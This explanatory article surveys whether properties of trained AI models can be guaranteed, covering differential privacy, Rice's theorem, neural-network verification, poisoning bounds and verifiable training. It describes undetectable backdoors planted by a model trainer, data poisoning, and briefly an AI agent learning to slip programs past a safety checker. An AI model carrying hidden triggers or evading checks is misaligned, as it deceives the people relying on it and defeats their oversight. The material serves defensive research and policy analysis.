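# Impossibility claims about guaranteed properties of large trained models

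## What it means to guarantee a property of a trained model

An impossibility claim about a trained AI model says that nobody can guarantee some property of it, for example that a language model holds no personal data, that its developer has removed a dangerous capability, or that no one has hidden a mechanism inside it. These claims vary in strength. Some are theorems, some are theorems only under an unproved assumption, and some are only observations that every method has failed so far. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of how developers make these models and a fairly exact idea of what a guarantee is.

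### How a model comes to behave as it does

A large AI model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number called a *weight*. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which together determine what it does with any input. An algorithm sets the weights during *training*. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, estimates that the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next word of a text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make the model better at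 reading X-rays or to make it decline certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, so anyone can fine-tune an *open-weight model*, whose weights the developer has made available for download.

If an ordinary program rejects loan applications when the applicant's income is below some figure, a reviewer can find and read the line of code that does it. A trained network has no such line. Its handling of low incomes is spread over a great many weights, most of which also play a part in other things. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Developers mostly learn what a model does by testing it after training. Systems in aviation and nuclear power often have to meet a numerical threshold of reliability, but according to the *International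 AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### The form of a guarantee

Testing can support a guarantee, but only of a certain kind. In the strict sense, a guarantee is a justified statement of this form:

> For every input in a stated class, and against every adversary in a stated class, the property holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

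Here δ (delta) is the chance of failure that the guarantee allows. The probability covers any randomness in the process, such as noise in training or the model's random choice among likely next words. An adversary is an imagined opponent whose access and resources the guarantor specifies. An adversary with *black-box access* can only query the model and read its answers, while one with *white-box access* can read all the weights. An adversary may have unlimited computing time or only a realistic amount, and may also be able to fine-tune the model.

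*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why the words "for every" matter. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications based on name, age, income, address and the amount requested. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back from the firm. Suppose it draws 3,000 at random and the classifier gets every one right. If the true error rate were one in a thousand or higher, this would happen at most about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3000 is roughly 0.05. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the classifier is right about *most* applications of the kind it usually receives.

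Now suppose the bank wants to know that the classifier behaves properly on *every* application. The firm may have planted a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. A customer who pays the firm learns how to alter the last few digits of the requested amount, and the classifier then approves the loan whatever the customer's income. Such applications hardly ever arise by chance, so random testing will miss them, whether the bank runs 3,000 tests or three million. The bank can't test every possible application either. If an application takes up 100 bits, there are about 10^30 possible ones, and a machine that had tested a billion a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a thousandth of them. A guarantee therefore has to come from reasoning about the weights, or from evidence of how the firm produced them.

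### What the three disputed properties quantify over

The claim that a model has no backdoors covers every input and every possible trigger. The adversary is difficult to deal with because they trained the model and know exactly what the inspector will look for.

*Capability removal* means making a model unable to do something, such as give working instructions for a weapon. A model that only refuses still has the ability and may show it when a user rewords the request. A guarantee of removal would have to cover every prompt and, for an open-weight model, all fine-tuning up to a stated amount, called the model's *tamper resistance*. Without that figure the claim has no definite meaning, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach the model the capability again.

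Anonymity means that, for every person whose data went into training, no adversary can recover that data from the model or tell that it was there. (EU law has its own test for when a model counts as anonymous.) The threat is *memorisation*, the storage of particular training examples in the weights in a form that someone can extract. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's account of an open-weight language model with one billion weights, describes one way to measure it. The developers gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match within a 10% edit distance as approximate. Earlier models in the same family showed some of both, but this one showed none. The test has the same limits as the bank's, since it covered only about a million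 samples from a corpus of 13 trillion tokens and prompted the model in only one way.

A person may also want their data removed from an existing model. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used the chosen data. The usual standard for success is *retrain equivalence*, which requires the altered model to match one trained from scratch without that data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "unlearning" more loosely, applying it to algorithms that suppress harmful capabilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that the terminology should match the guarantee, so a method that only stops a model from revealing something should have a different name. This is a good objection because a model can have either property without the other. It may not reveal a phone number that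 still affects its weights, and a model retrained without one document may still recite a fact from it because ten others contained the same fact.

### Differential privacy, a guarantee with numbers

For anonymity there is a guarantee that fills in every blank of the general form. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of a computation, here the training of a model. Let M be the training procedure, including some deliberate random noise. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

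> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where e is about 2.718. With a small ε (epsilon), training gives nearly the same spread of possible models whether or not the person took part, so nobody can learn much about that person's part from the finished model. The inequality covers every set of outcomes, and with it every attack, including attacks by someone who holds the weights and has unlimited computing time. It is a property of the procedure. An inspector handed only the weights could not read ε off them.

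The value of ε limits how confident an attacker can become that a particular person's record is in the dataset. Consider the case where δ = 0 and an attacker knows every record except whether Anna's is included. Before seeing the model, the attacker thinks the odds that it is included are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula, which is at most e^ε, so the attacker's belief that Anna is in the data can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives a version of this bound for any starting belief. The maximum is about 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, which gives Anna almost no protection. It also depends on the starting belief, so an attacker who gives Anna a 1% chance of being in the data can reach 2.7% at ε = 1 and nearly 97% at ε = 8. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and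 audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) proposes choosing the highest acceptable belief first and calculating ε from it. With even starting odds, a maximum of 75% requires an ε of about 1.1.

The δ loosens the guarantee somewhat. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proves that δ can be converted, at a slightly larger ε, into a small probability that the limit on the ratio fails. In the paper's simulations of one common way of adding noise, the limits on belief failed at a rate several orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum.

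These percentages are upper bounds for an attacker who knows every record but one, and real attackers usually know less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows a pool of candidate records and must work out which half the trainer used. Some procedures limit that attacker to a success rate of two in three even though they don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. A large ε is therefore weak evidence of danger, but it does mean that the formula no longer provides the protection and that any remaining protection depends on assumptions about the attacker.

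The unit of protection matters as much as ε. *VaultGemma* was trained with ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, so someone who starts at even odds on whether a particular unit was in the training data can become at most about 88% confident. But the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the sampling could include a single document up to seven times, with each repeat counting as a separate unit. In the worst case the epsilons add up to 14, which lets the odds shift by a factor of over a million. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to per-record guarantees in general. At ε = 3, someone who repeats a secret in five emails has a bound of e^15, more than three million. Sharper accounting gives a better bound than simple addition, but the protection still weakens quickly as repeats increase. The paper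 adds that a person's secrets often appear in other people's records, as when parents write to each other about a child, and limiting the influence of the child's own data doesn't protect those secrets.

### Five kinds of claim that a guarantee is out of reach

*Undecidability* is the most sweeping. A question is undecidable when no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists exactly when some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run does not, so every filter for such a ban will misjudge infinitely many texts. The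 proof does not establish how often a filter errs in ordinary use, and a perfect filter is possible in principle if output length is capped. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses Rice's theorem (1953) to draw a similar conclusion about attempts to govern AI agents by analysing the programs they write. Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language, so it does not rule out a proof about one particular network with inputs of limited size.

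A *conditional impossibility* holds only if some computing problem is as hard as experts believe. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple networks, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one if particular cryptographic problems are hard.

A *lower bound* allows the guarantee but sets a minimum on what must be given up for it, such as accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt an older theorem about averaging many users' data under differential privacy. For some datasets, the squared error of any private method must be at least roughly proportional to d × Δ² / N², where d is how many numbers each user contributes, Δ is how large a contribution can be, and N is the number of users. If Δ grows with the square root of d, as they expect, the bound becomes d² / N², so accuracy requires N to be much larger than d. No model with trillions of weights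 has that many users. However, the theorem is about averages. They argue, plausibly, that training a large model is no easier than averaging because training consists largely of averaging.

Some proofs rule out only one family of methods. These are *method-limited impossibilities*. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten. It proves, for linear models, that such a method makes two models trained on the same data in a different order diverge, so at least one ends up far from the retrained model. The proof does not cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for unlearning during training.

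The last category is *empirical difficulty*, which involves no proof and can change as new methods appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards that fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense, and unlearning algorithms whose effects do not last. It also finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a fairly high rate.

Three questions bring out the differences: what exactly does the claim rule out, for whom, and under which premises?

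| Claim | What it rules out | For whom | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability: Amer and colleagues | A filter with no errors in either direction | Anyone building a filter, with any amount of computing | The model can produce every finite text; no algorithm decides the policy |
| Conditional impossibility: Goldwasser and colleagues | Telling backdoored weights from clean ones | Inspectors with realistic computing time | Certain cryptographic problems are hard; simple networks of a given type |
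| Lower bound: El-Mhamdi and colleagues | Privacy together with high accuracy | Anyone using differential privacy | Worst-case data; many more dimensions than users; training is as hard as averaging |
| Method-limited impossibility: Yu and colleagues | Retrain equivalence for every training history | Those whose method sees only the data to be forgotten | Training in stages; linear models |
| Empirical difficulty: *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nothing | Developers who have tried so far | None |

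A guarantee that a trained model has some property covers every case, so one exception refutes it. A proof that such a guarantee is impossible may therefore show only that exceptions exist. They could be common, or so rare that no user ever meets one.

Promises of a guarantee need as much questioning as claims that a guarantee is impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be "impossible". It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly to help buyers think about such offers. The buyer should ask for ε, δ and the unit of protection. Where no exact guarantee is available, Amer and colleagues recommend that whoever writes a rule state what error rate the rule tolerates, under what pattern of use and against which adversary.

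## The case that some guarantees are impossible in principle

Some researchers hold that certain guarantees will stay out of reach however good the tools become. Verifiably safe general AI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations", as Gumbau Mezquita writes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Two arguments carry most of the weight. One comes from logic and concerns what an algorithm can find out about a program. The other comes from statistics and concerns what anyone can learn from data that strangers supply. (Cryptography provides a separate argument about hidden backdoors.)

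### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about non-trivial *behavioural* properties of programs. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. For example, "never deletes a file" is behavioural, but "has fewer than a hundred lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

> For every non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

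The proof builds on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If an algorithm D could always answer this question correctly, we could write a program G that reads the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G then runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own code, it runs forever if D outputs that G stops, and it stops if D outputs that G runs forever. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist.

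The second half of the proof connects other questions to the halting problem. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must approve each one from its code. A program must never open a certain safe. For any program M and any input, one can write a new program that silently runs M on that input and opens the safe if M stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a gatekeeper who could sort all programs correctly could solve the halting problem. For other properties, the proof replaces opening the safe with behavior that differs on that property from a program that does nothing.

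Such programs can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program passes all tests of up to a million steps and would pass much longer ones, since there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

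Pérez-Acle also distinguishes proving a violation from proving compliance, which the bare theorem does not. A gatekeeper who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, so finite evidence can prove a violation, but it cannot prove safety in every case. Confidentiality is harder to verify because neither compliance nor violation can always be proved. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one seems to have ended early, the program may only be slow.

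Any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program will fail to certify some safe ones, however long it is. Given such a rulebook, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and act unsafely, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. No certificate can therefore exist, which means the program is safe but the rulebook cannot certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure.

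### From programs to AI systems

Several papers apply the theorem to AI governance. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) considers two rules that a company might set for an AI agent: it may use only approved services, and it must stay within its refund limit. Both rules concern behaviour, so no analysis can correctly determine, for every possible agent program, whether it follows them. The paper calls the difference between what governance systems promise and what they can prove an "accountability gap", and attributes it to mathematics rather than poor engineering. *The Two Boundaries* concludes that each filter added to a layered defence removes some of the remaining risk but never all of it.

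*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the certification of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can handle most intellectual tasks. The paper defines AGI formally and proves that no procedure can always tell from an arbitrary agent's description whether the agent meets the definition. An agent cannot contain such a procedure for judging itself either. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that lecturers discuss such consequences straight after the proof, including that guarantees of aligned behaviour in AI systems "can never be total".

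Gumbau Mezquita takes the argument furthest. Even if an inspector could certify a system that can rewrite its own code, whether the next version will still be safe is another non-trivial question about behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies again. Having a second AI do the inspecting doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system must itself be general, so it would need inspecting too.

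### One fixed network is a finite object

All of these results concern a procedure that must be right about every program, whereas a buyer or a regulator usually wants to know about one model. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is finding out which. For a trained network, an inspector could in principle find out by running it on every possible input, since its weights take up a fixed number of bits, its input has a maximum length, and it computes each output in a fixed number of steps.

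In practice there are far too many inputs to check one by one, as there were for the bank with its loan applications. A better method is to reason about whole regions of inputs at once, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues did in *Reluplex* (2017). They worked with networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units pass their number on and which output zero, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities that standard software solves quickly. But n units allow 2^n combinations. The paper proves that checking even simple properties is *NP-complete*, meaning that it belongs to a large group of problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

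Katz and colleagues' algorithm decides whether a ReLU unit is active or inactive only when the calculation requires it, and often it never does. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and so about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units. They proved several properties, for example that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a proof is a full guarantee because it covers every input in a stated region, and they obtained it even though the problem is intractable in the worst case.

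Language models are harder to check. Most use a design called the transformer, and *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the part of it that reads and classifies a text. The paper examines the problem of deciding whether any text makes the network give a chosen answer. This problem is undecidable for an idealised transformer with exact arithmetic and texts of any length. It becomes decidable if the length of the text is limited or if each number has a fixed number of bits, as on real chips. With fixed bits, however, every correct algorithm still takes exponential time on some cases.

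*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds a similar result for another design, which processes text by updating an internal state of fixed size. With L layers, d dimensions and b bits per number, a checker only needs to consider texts of up to 2^(2Ldb) symbols. The question is therefore decidable, but even for a toy model with 2 layers, 16 dimensions and 8-bit numbers, the limit is 2^512 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

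Worst cases do not determine what tools can do with the networks people actually build, and the tools have improved a lot since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list test networks that range from about 100 weights to 138 million. A model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger than the largest of these. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 weights, and their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. The tools had to show that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture would alter the label these transformers gave it.

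That property is at least easy to write as an inequality. It is far from clear how to do the same for "gives no useful help with building a weapon", and proving a property requires stating it exactly. For a model considered on its own, then, the obstacles are the amount of computation that checking takes and the lack of a specification, rather than undecidability.

### Agents with tools and memory

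Defenders of the in-principle view can reasonably reply that many models now work as agents, which run in a loop, keep notes in files, and write and execute programs. Such a system resembles a general program much more closely than does a network that answers once and stops.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a fixed ReLU network with at most four units in each layer, whose output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. Deciding whether any starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region is NP-complete if the limit on the number of rounds is modest compared with the size of the problem. The problem becomes exponentially harder if the limit is written in ordinary digits, because a short number can then specify an extremely long run. With no limit it is undecidable, because the loop can simulate any computer program.

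The imitation depends on storing an entire memory in the digits of a single number, with no limit on how many digits there are, but real chips round numbers off. An agent can get extra memory from files, but disks are finite, so its behaviour remains decidable in the strict sense, though deciding it may be impractical. A machine with m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend on the order of 2^m steps on some program of roughly m bits. The proof adds a time limit to the halting problem argument: the program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. For a thousand bytes of memory, 2^m is 2^8000. The checker must also have about as much memory as the programs it judges. A 2025 theorem on filters shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it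 guards cannot catch every harmful prompt.

To test how often an inspector would meet such a program, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none. The programs that defeat a checker are those built to defeat it. However, an agent's code is not random, and an agent that has learned to get its programs past a particular checker is closer to the adversary in the proof than to the random sample.

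Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any one finite system is decidable, though the computation required is prohibitive. The argument instead relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. A system that keeps modifying itself might turn into any of countless finite configurations, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover all of them. The mathematics is sound, but a guarantee for every possible successor is a very strong demand. A developer who only wants a guarantee for this month's version can hold back the next version until someone has checked it.

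Gumbau Mezquita further concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe. Rice's theorem does not support this, because it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program might rewrite its chess strategy every night but keep a fixed final step that lets through only legal moves. A short proof shows that this program will never make an illegal move, even though what it computes keeps changing.

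### Restricting the programs

The most promising answer to the argument from logic is to stop asking about arbitrary programs, as the chess program illustrates. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test can tell for every AI model whether it is aligned. They propose building models from a finite set of operations, each proven to be aligned, and requiring that a model always stop after finitely many steps. Alignment would then be a property of the architecture, so nobody would need to test for it afterwards.

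Pérez-Acle states exactly when a restriction of this kind works. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, though the list may include or omit other safe programs. Engineers already use such lists. The verifier for eBPF, a type of operating-system extension, admits only extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. The number of harmless programs a simple list rejects depends on the rule and the size of the programs. In a complete survey of tiny machines, the rule "contains no forbidden instruction" admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

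A designer can also leave the programs unchanged and restrict what they can do. Nobody can always tell from an agent's code whether it will exceed its refund limit, but a payment service can enforce the limit on every agent by keeping a running total and refusing any refund that would exceed it. *The Two Boundaries* generalises this approach. Its agents can run any computation, but they can act only by submitting a request in a fixed format, which a checker reads without analysing the agent's program. The method suits rules about who may do what. It helps less with rules about content, because an email to a permitted address has the right format whether or not it contains a lie. The paper therefore limits its claims to actions.

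### Training on data from strangers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. By security they mean privacy and resistance to *poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. Their argument is about how the model is trained, so restricting what an agent may do afterwards does not weaken it.

The argument starts with the training data. Vetted text is scarce. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books together have perhaps 10^13. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce 10^15 words in a decade, which makes their text very tempting to train on. Social media conversations made up half the training data of Google's Pathways Language Model. Much of this material is private, and some of it comes from fake accounts, of which Facebook removed 6 billion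 in 2019 alone.

Two other features make the problem worse. First, large models have been most accurate when they fit their training data completely, including details that occur only once. (Separate theorems address how far this is unavoidable.) Second, the people who supply the data differ widely. Asked to complete the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is", some will write Roger Federer, others Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. No single model can agree with all of them, and a malicious contribution does not stand out among so many honest differences.

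El-Mhamdi and colleagues reach a theorem by comparing training with averaging. At each step, a training algorithm works out how the weights would have to change to fit each user's data better, then applies the average of those changes. In one textbook problem, training and averaging are the same task. If each user submits a list of numbers and the algorithm looks for the weights with the smallest total squared distance from all the lists, the answer is exactly the average of the lists. A method that could train securely on *every* learning problem could therefore also average securely, so any limit on secure averaging also limits secure training in general.

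### How large the bounds are

The limit for poisoning has a proof that fits in a paragraph. Ten users each submit a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is malicious. Nine submit −1 and one submits +1. If the +1 is the malicious entry, the honest average is −1. If one of the −1s is malicious, the honest average is (−8 + 1)/9, or about −0.78. The algorithm sees the same ten numbers in both cases and has to give one answer. The two correct answers are 2/9 apart, so in one of the cases it is off by at least 1/9. With N users, f of them malicious, and contributions that can lie up to a distance Δ from zero, the same reasoning gives:

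> For every method of averaging, there is a case in which the error is at least f / (N − f) × Δ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply this result to a model with 10^12 weights and one malicious user in a thousand. They expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of weights, which makes it a million here. The error would then be at least 1,000. They conclude that little can be guaranteed about models of this size and call for a moratorium on deploying them at scale. They argue that testing can't replace guarantees, because 15% of each day's Google searches have never been made before.

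An error of 1,000 is small compared with a Δ of a million, at 0.1%. Spread evenly over the weights, it is 0.001 per weight, compared with around 1 for a typical user's own contribution. At that level the bound restricts methods very little, and a method that met it exactly would do very well by this measure. The bound becomes restrictive when there are many attackers.

| Share of users who are malicious | Smallest worst-case error, as a share of Δ | The same with Δ = 1,000,000 |
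|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 11% | 111,000 |
| One third | 50% | 500,000 |
| One half | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Fake accounts number in the billions, so the lower rows are plausible for a developer who takes in all data. The upper rows are not fully reassuring either. A lower bound gives the minimum worst-case damage under any method, and a poor method will allow more. Attackers can also concentrate their influence, and a total shift of 1,000 does much more harm if it falls on the few weights that matter for one topic.

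The privacy bound is looser still. For a model with d = 10^12 weights, N = 10^9 users and a squared contribution size of Δ² = 10^12, its rough form, d × Δ² / N², gives a squared error of at least a million. The full theorem divides this by the fourth power of the logarithm of 2d, about 640,000, which gives a figure between 1 and 2, before accounting for a constant and a factor that grows as the privacy requirement gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer that accuracy requires far more users than weights, but this follows only if the total error over all the weights must be small. Relative to the size of the contributions, and ignoring the constant and the privacy factor, the bound is severe only when there are about a thousand users or fewer.

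The step from averaging to language models is the weakest part of the argument. Both theorems measure error as a distance between lists of numbers, while users of a model care about its predictions. A network with more weights than it needs can compute nearly the same function with many different weight settings, so it may predict well even if its weights are far from the ideal ones. The bounds therefore look alarming for large models but are less closely connected to their accuracy.

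The theorem also does not directly cover data poisoning, because it assumes attackers can submit any numbers they like, whereas someone who poisons a web page can submit only text. Some of the same researchers have proved that the two attacks are equally powerful for linear and logistic regression, but only under assumptions that include convexity, which deep networks do not satisfy.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that training can be made resistant to poisoning if honest users form a majority, all draw their data from the same source, and each supply enough of it. They consider this unrealistic for language, because people differ from one another. Their proposals start with the suppliers of data. One is to give every person a single verifiable identity, so that nobody can pose as a thousand users. This would lower f, and therefore the smallest error that the theorem allows.

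## The case that guarantees can be had by changing how models are built

Verified identities would weaken the poisoning theorem by changing one of its premises. The same approach works against other impossibility proofs, because designers control many of their premises. For example, the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable assumes that an untrusted firm picks the random numbers used in training, but a customer could insist on supplying them. Researchers taking this approach have changed how a model runs, how its trainer accounts for the training, and what separates the model from the outside world.

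### Adding noise to the input

A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen and colleagues (2019) studied in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gives a guarantee against such changes. Instead of running a classifier f once on a picture x, the user runs it on many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). If f gives the leading answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a distance R of x, where

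> R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16. When the runner-up has all the remaining probability, as in this example, the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), the form in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023).

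The formula works because moving the picture a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. For a given p_A, the probability of the leading answer falls most when the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. It then falls from Φ(2.33) to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), which is still 63% at r = 1 and reaches 50% at r = 1.16, where another answer could be equally likely. Because this is the worst case, the bound holds whatever the internal structure of f.

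Smoothing therefore avoids the hardness of verification, since nobody has to analyse the weights. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), certifying classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was intractable with earlier methods and became possible with smoothing. The theorem even covers a classifier from a dishonest trainer, although Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

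The certificate covers one picture at a time and guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. The distance it covers is also small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a distance of 1.16 allows an attacker to change all of them by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rotating the picture usually moves it much further than that, and rewording a request for weapon instructions is not a small change in this sense either.

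The user also cannot know p_A exactly. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius is still only 1.9. A much larger radius requires more noise, which destroys detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues plotted the share of test pictures that smoothing both classified correctly and certified. This share fell gradually as the required radius grew, then dropped abruptly to zero.

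### Proving that training ran as agreed

Smoothing works on an already trained model. In *verifiable training*, the trainer has to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a possible way for the bank to avoid undetectable backdoors in its loan classifier, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers too. In their hardest case to detect, the firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and rigs only the randomness. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or the firm could prove that it drew them properly. A group of servers could also generate them jointly. Each server would commit to a number before seeing the others, and the sum of the numbers would be random as long as at least one server was honest.

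The proof can be a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a computation is correct without revealing the private data in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works. The trainer first publishes *commitments*, short fingerprints that fix the data and the starting weights so that nobody can swap them later. It then rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs. Finally, the trainer proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy every equation.

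Most of the equations are long sums, because multiplying matrices means adding up products. A method called *sumcheck* can check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds. In each round the trainer sends a short polynomial and the checker replies with a random number. A trainer who claims a false total must send a false polynomial at some point. Two different quadratic polynomials agree in at most two places, so the checker's random number almost certainly reveals the false polynomial. If the prime has 64 bits, the chance that a false total passes all 30 rounds is below one in 10^17.

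Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a great deal of computation. Training is harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often random, and carries its state from step to step (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handles far larger models by proving only a lighter form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that it takes two to four minutes to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of a thousand steps would need up to three days of proving, which a customer could reasonably ask for. At the same ratio, proving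 a three-month run of full training would take 250 years on the same hardware.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the work of verification by checking only a sample of the training steps. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every step, links the records in a chain, and replays some steps at random. On a language model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The guarantee is weaker, though, because some falsified steps can go unchecked. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who falsifies 500 steps escapes detection 0.7% of the time, but one who falsifies a single step escapes 99% of the time, and a single step could be enough to swap in different weights. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's machine and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter it.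 The checker holds the starting weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues' result means that inspecting them is not enough, so they have to come from an honest source.

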